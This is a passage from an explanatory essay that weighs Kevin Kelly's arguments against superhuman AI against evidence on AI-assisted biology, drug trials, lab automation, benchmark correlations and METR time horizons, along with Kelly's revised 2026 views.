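The pattern resembles CRISPR, but nobody has shown that the new system can edit genes. Anthropic's scientists do not know what it does, and no journal had reviewed the work when Scripps News reported on it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that he had shared unpublished drafts about the enzymes with Claude and feared that Anthropic had trained later models on those drafts. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists could not access them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*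 says there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

Buckmaster had raised a similar question about Navier–Stokes, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI at first could not rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the result.

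If Mestre's suspicion is right, the figure of 21 hours doesn't include years of his group's work. Even if it is wrong, Claude searched genes that other scientists had collected from oceans and soil, and drew on a 2022 experiment that measured the RNA in infected microbes. Either way, AI sped up the search, but biologists still have to find out in a laboratory what the enzymes do. An AI that worked this out from the sequences alone, and was right at the first laboratory test more than once, would count against Kelly's argument.

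### Robots in the laboratory

Automation could loosen Kelly's limit by speeding up experiments. In 2023 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that their A-Lab, in which robots mix powders, heat them and analyse the products, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Human chemists, including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, examined the results and argued that the laboratory had discovered no new materials, because its software had analysed the X-ray measurements incorrectly and some of the compounds were already known.

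OpenAI reported in February 2026 that one of its models had designed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and the companies say this cut the cost by 40 per cent. The work took six rounds, and the model could plan each round only after the previous one had finished. Anthropic has also opened a laboratory, where it is studying whether AI can run robots with little human help, according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*.

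Robots work at night and run many tests at once, so they save the most time when people cause the delay. They can't make a cell divide sooner, so Kelly's limit still applies in an automated laboratory. But the wait may be hours or days per round of experiments, which leaves room for very fast progress.

### Medicine

Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, repeats Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the preparation of study documents from over ten weeks to ten minutes. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and ten weeks is less than 2 per cent of ten years. The trials take much longer. Phase 1 mostly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 tests it in hundreds or thousands of patients.

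Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is the clearest case of AI design that has reached patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. Getting from the protein to the molecule took about 18 months, much less than usual. In a phase 2 trial published in June 2025, about six years after the project began, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on the placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the difference could shrink in a larger trial.

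Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has gone further. Its designers used physical simulation as well as machine learning, so not everyone counts it as an AI drug. The Japanese company Takeda began phase 3 trials in late 2023 and announced in December 2025 that they had succeeded. The main measurement came after only 16 weeks of treatment. Takeda spent much of the rest of the two years recruiting patients and following them for longer.

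AI can also help without making any trial shorter. About one in ten drugs that enter trials is approved, so if better design doubled that share, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs. A 2024 review found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, better than the usual rate, but only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2, which is about average. So far, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will cure people.

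Clinical trials do not always take many years. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December. Governments paid for factories before the trial results were known, and the virus was so common that a trial of 30,000 people produced results within months. Even so, testing the vaccine took more than a hundred times as long as designing it.

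The limit Kelly describes is strictest in medicine, where only a model that can replace clinical trials would refute him. The model's makers could test it by publishing its predictions for the next 100 new drugs before anyone tries them in people. About 90 of those drugs would fail, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about 90% of the time. To replace the trials, a model would have to identify the ten or so drugs that work and predict their side effects.

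## Can one intelligence be superhuman in every way?

A clinical trial limits how soon an AI can get results, not how capable it is. Kelly wrote about capability in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", an April 2017 essay for the technology magazine *Backchannel*. Audiences kept asking him whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that humanity would die out. Kelly finds five assumptions behind this fear and answers each with a counterclaim.

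| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| Engineers will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | People do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not either |
| Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how closely they can copy it |
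| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The last counterclaim is his thinkism argument again. The other four concern what kinds of mind are possible.

### No ladder of minds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew intelligence as a single line, with animals near one end and geniuses further along. Kelly objects that this treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. He describes a mind as a bundle of abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, each of which can be stronger or weaker. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person overall. Kelly says that nobody can correctly rank a parrot, a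 dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

Kelly sees the human mind as a specialised tool for surviving on Earth. In Every's *how to predict the future like kevin kelly*, he calls humans "an edge species" in the space of possible minds. He compares a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs adequately and none very well, because engineers must always trade one quality for another. The New Atlantis, usually unsympathetic to Kelly's futurism, praised the essay for not treating intelligence as a single thing.

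Kelly supports his picture with a chart by the biologist David Hillis, which arranges living species around a circle, all equally far from their common ancestor at the centre. Bacteria and people have been evolving for the same length of time, but the chart shows descent, not ability. Species that have evolved for equally long can still differ in ability, just as whales and bacteria differ in size.

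Some animals do seem to fall into a rough order of intelligence. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined many studies of learning and problem-solving in primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better across different kinds of test. Nobody has a comparable ranking for parrots and octopuses, whose bodies and senses differ so much that a fair test is hard to devise.

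### Ahead on every dimension

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can exceed another on all of them. Height and weight are different dimensions, for example, but an elephant is both taller and heavier than a mouse.

The more dimensions intelligence has, the less likely it is that one of two similar minds is ahead in all of them. Suppose two minds differ in ten unrelated abilities, and each is equally likely to be ahead in any of them. The chance that one of them is ahead in all ten is 1 in 512. But if one mind has a 98 per cent chance of being ahead in each ability, its chance of being ahead in all ten is about 82 per cent. We therefore can't conclude much from Kelly's picture of intelligence without knowing how large the differences between the minds are.

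His point about trade-offs has a similar gap. An engineer with a fixed budget has to choose between abilities, but some systems have larger budgets than others. A program that uses 300 units of computing on each of ten skills may beat one that uses 100 units on chess alone, even at chess. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that one learning method, AlphaZero, had taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and beaten a leading program in each. Kelly could reply that AlphaZero had to train separately for each game, so DeepMind had one method but three specialised players. But a general system can also use a specialist's skill, as when a language model that plays chess badly runs a chess program and copies its moves.

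Kelly is on firmer ground when he says that no one entity will do everything people do better than they do. That is a very demanding standard, and a machine can be dangerous or useful without meeting it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered the essay directly in *Human Compatible* (2019). He pointed out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. This is no comfort to the chimpanzees, whose survival depends on what people decide. (Later studies found that people who practised the memory test could match the best chimpanzee, but Russell needs only one ability in which an animal is ahead.)

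Kelly's own comparison with flight supports Russell. Engineers gave aeroplanes fixed wings instead of copying the flapping wings of birds, and Kelly calls this "alien flying". An airliner cannot land on a twig or feed itself, but it flies faster and carries more than any bird, which is what matters for moving passengers across an ocean.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a slight advantage can have large effects when two sides compete, even if extra thinking brings smaller and smaller gains. A player who wins 55 per cent of games will usually win a 101-game match, by the same arithmetic as Condorcet's jury.

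### How high is the ceiling?

Kelly's third counterclaim concerns the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that all computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time. (He dates it to 1950, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published their work in 1936.) Real machines have neither, he points out, so a computer might imitate a brain correctly but too slowly to be useful. He therefore thinks that only something like living tissue will ever think very much like a person. If he is right, copying a human mind on a computer will take a great deal of time and memory. But an AI would not have to think like a person to surpass one, and Kelly expects AIs to be useful because they think differently.

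He then argues that intelligence must have a limit, since temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to have one, and asks why people could not already be at that limit. But a limit may exist and still be very far away. Nothing can travel faster than light, for example, but light is about ten million times faster than a cheetah, which runs at about 100 kilometres an hour.

The physical limits of the human brain give reason to doubt that evolution reached the maximum possible intelligence. The brain has to fit through the birth canal and runs on about 25 watts, and its fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 120 metres a second, over a million times slower than light. Bostrom also suggests that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since they started one as soon as they were able to.

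In chess, the ceiling on ability is clearly above the best humans. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, and the best programs are usually rated several hundred points higher, though the lead is approximate because people and programs are rated in separate pools. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a program with a 700-point lead would score about 98 per cent of the points on average. Chess has fixed rules, and other abilities may have lower ceilings, but Kelly's argument gives no reason to think those ceilings are at the human level.

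### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a similar argument in "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" in November 2017. He too held that general intelligence does not exist. Under a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem, all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Every mind is therefore good at only some problems, and Chollet thought that its body and surroundings determine which. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive long. He added that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books and tools, so one clever machine could not by itself rebuild what a civilisation had built.

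Chollet also argued that self-improving systems already exist and do not improve at a runaway pace. Science, for example, produces tools that help scientists do more science, but he thought that exponentially more people and money had produced only steady progress because each discovery is harder than the last.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied the following month. He accepted that no mind is good at every logically possible problem, but argued that most of those problems are pure noise, while the real world has regularities that a mind can learn. People went to the Moon with much the same brains that had evolved among makers of stone tools, something chimpanzees' brains did not let them do. Generality can therefore be a matter of degree, and a machine could be more general than a person.

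This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem matters here, since an AI has to work in this world and not in an average of all possible ones.

Chollet's point about surroundings is stronger. In October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, given only the rules of Go, played against itself for three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a machine can do without human knowledge. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, which it cannot do for a cell or a company. Chollet's comparison with science is weaker. Scientists' tools improved while their brains stayed the same, so the comparison does not show what would happen if their brains improved too.

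### Is there a general factor in AI?

Researchers can check whether an AI's abilities are correlated, as Woolley and colleagues did for small groups of people. The method goes back to the British psychologist Charles Spearman, who applied it to school marks in 1904. Researchers use it to look for a *general factor*, a single score for each person that accounts for as much of the variation across all the tests as possible.

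The size of the general factor depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If the correlation between every pair of *n* tests is *r*, the largest single component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. For ten tests, this is 10 per cent if they are unrelated and 55 per cent if the correlations are 0.5. The general factor in human intelligence tests usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent, so people's abilities are substantially related but still differ in many ways.

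Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis of AI models in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). One dimension accounted for about half of the variation in their scores on standard tests. He called a second, smaller one "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. These models were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues had found that one dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in scores among language models with openly available weights.

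These results count against the idea that AI abilities are mostly separate, but they do not show why the abilities are correlated. Learning one skill may help a model with others, or companies may work on all the skills at once. Newer models also use more computing power. Similarly, if we tested children aged five to fifteen together, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and the general factor would partly measure age.

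A general factor among AIs also doesn't show how they compare with people on the same tests, because every new model could beat the last one at everything and still be worse than a child at folding laundry.

### Have AI's abilities grown exponentially?

In 2017 Kelly said that only the inputs to AI, such as computing power, were growing exponentially, and that its abilities were not doubling every three years, "or even every 10 years". He had asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence, and Kurzweil replied that AI advances in levels, each of which needs exponentially more computing than the last. If each level takes ten times as much computing, and computing grows tenfold every four years, AI will gain one level every four years. Kelly took this as support for his view, but whether it supports him depends on how much ability each level adds.

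*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if there is a single scale on which to rank it. This is a problem for people who forecast an intelligence explosion, but also for Kelly, because without such a scale he cannot say that intelligence is growing slowly either. He tries to avoid the problem by saying that growth is not exponential "no matter how you measure it", but one good counterexample would refute that claim.

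METR, a Californian organisation that tests AI systems, has supplied a candidate. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls:

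chance of success = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

If *b* is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks but only 20 per cent of four-hour ones.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent but hardly changed this rate. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

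On this measure, AI's abilities have grown exponentially, much faster than the rates Kelly rejected. But METR's series starts with models from 2019, so it cannot show that he was wrong about 2017. Models still fail half the tasks at the horizon, and tidy test tasks are easier than most jobs, where goals change and other people are involved.

A model whose horizon doubles is not necessarily twice as intelligent, either. Suppose a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake. Its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is about 6.6 hours. At 95 per cent, it is about 13.5 hours. Halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the horizon, although an observer watching for one hour would barely notice the difference.

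Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines many tests, shows progress over the same years as closer to a straight line, with a steeper slope since 2024. The two measures are compatible because equal steps on Epoch's scale multiply a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, so steady growth on one scale can be exponential on another. Kelly was right that the inputs were growing exponentially, but wrong to assume that no useful measure of the output could do the same.

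### Uneven abilities

AI has also progressed unevenly, as one would expect from Kelly's view. METR compared several fields in July 2025 and found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. Horizons were growing exponentially in most of the fields, but Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly.

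Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues called this a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023. They gave 758 management consultants a range of tasks and let some of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited it. On one task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Newer models would do better at that task, but users still have trouble telling where a model's abilities end.

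AI's uneven abilities support Kelly's claim that an AI will not resemble a person with every ability enhanced, but not his reassurance about danger. A system that cannot fold laundry may still be very good at breaking into computers.

Kelly expected many specialised minds, and so far he has been partly right. AlphaFold, a specialist, predicts protein shapes far better than any person. But Claude, a general-purpose model, writes most of Anthropic's new code and has searched gene databases for enzymes. In 2017 Kelly expected "none that will be general purpose", which poorly describes the most widely used AI systems today.

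### What Kelly says now

Even in 2017, Kelly admitted he might be wrong, put the chance of an AI Singularity above zero and supported work on making AI friendly. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which he thought was worth guarding against but should not govern climate policy or city planning. But astronomers can track large asteroids and calculate their paths. Kelly had no similar basis for calling superhuman AI "highly unlikely", and he gave no numerical estimate.

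By 2026 Kelly was less sure of his first counterclaim. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he says that nobody knows whether intelligence has one dimension or many. This is a real retreat, because he cannot call "smarter than humans" meaningless if he doesn't know how many dimensions intelligence has. He compares AI engineers to the builders of early steam engines, who wasted decades because they had no theory of heat. A theory of intelligence might show whether today's language models reach 1 per cent or 90 per cent of what their chips allow. He still expects people to invent thousands of new kinds of mind, including some for mathematical proofs, some for household robots and one to manage the climate.

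He had already tried to list the main parts of intelligence earlier that year. The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* names three:

- *Knowledge reasoning* is what language models learn from text. Kelly says that they already greatly exceed people at it.
- *World sense* is a grasp of how physical things behave, such as knowing that an object still exists when it is out of sight. He thinks that AI has some of this, enough to drive Waymo's cars better than people do, but not enough for general-purpose robots.
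- *Continuous learning* is the ability to improve from experience on the job. Kelly finds it missing from AI, and gives this as a major reason why agents had not replaced human workers.

He overstates the last point when he says that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and read them later, and AI agents can keep files of what went wrong. But a note helps only if the system finds and applies it, and ordinary use does not change the network's connections. A person who practises a skill for a month gets better at it without looking up notes.

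*Three Modes of Cognition* also gives a possible route to the kind of machine Kelly called a myth in 2017. He thinks the three modes together could make "something like a human intelligence". Systems that already surpass people at reasoning from text might also surpass them at most paid work if engineers added continuous learning and improved the systems' world sense. Kelly allows that there may be other components nobody has found, and he does not know whether present neural networks can learn continuously. Still, needing three modes is a much smaller obstacle than the vast space of unknown dimensions he described nine years earlier.

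上观新闻's *AI时代学什么？* (2026) reports that Kelly again described AIs as "artificial aliens" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, and said that AI would lack certain human qualities even if it copied most of the others.

He also still expects many kinds of AI. In the 2017 essay, he predicted "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion", referring to the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record. In "Swarm Intelligence", published on 12 October 2026, Kelly imagines a world fifty years ahead in which most AI is invisible, and thinks this outcome more likely than "one huge AI in the sky". Six days later, La Máquina de Von Neumann's *La nueva explosión cámbrica de Kevin Kelly* (2026) welcomed a short article by Kelly as a change from the usual AI analysts.

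Kelly admits that AI has not developed this way so far. The Technium's *Most Improbable Agent of You* says that AI is probably more centralised today than it will ever be again, because the most reliable way to improve it is to make it bigger. Internazionale's *Parentesi* (2026) reports that he expects this to change because eight billion human brains show that intelligence can be small and use little energy, and because the computing an AI needs halves every eight months. He would rather have a world run by a billion AIs than by three or four.

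At that rate, an AI would need about 1/180 as much computing after five years, and a model as good as today's best might well run on a personal device. But the owners of large data centres could use the same savings to run 180 times as many copies, or to build something much more capable. Small AIs could therefore spread everywhere while a few owners still controlled the strongest ones.
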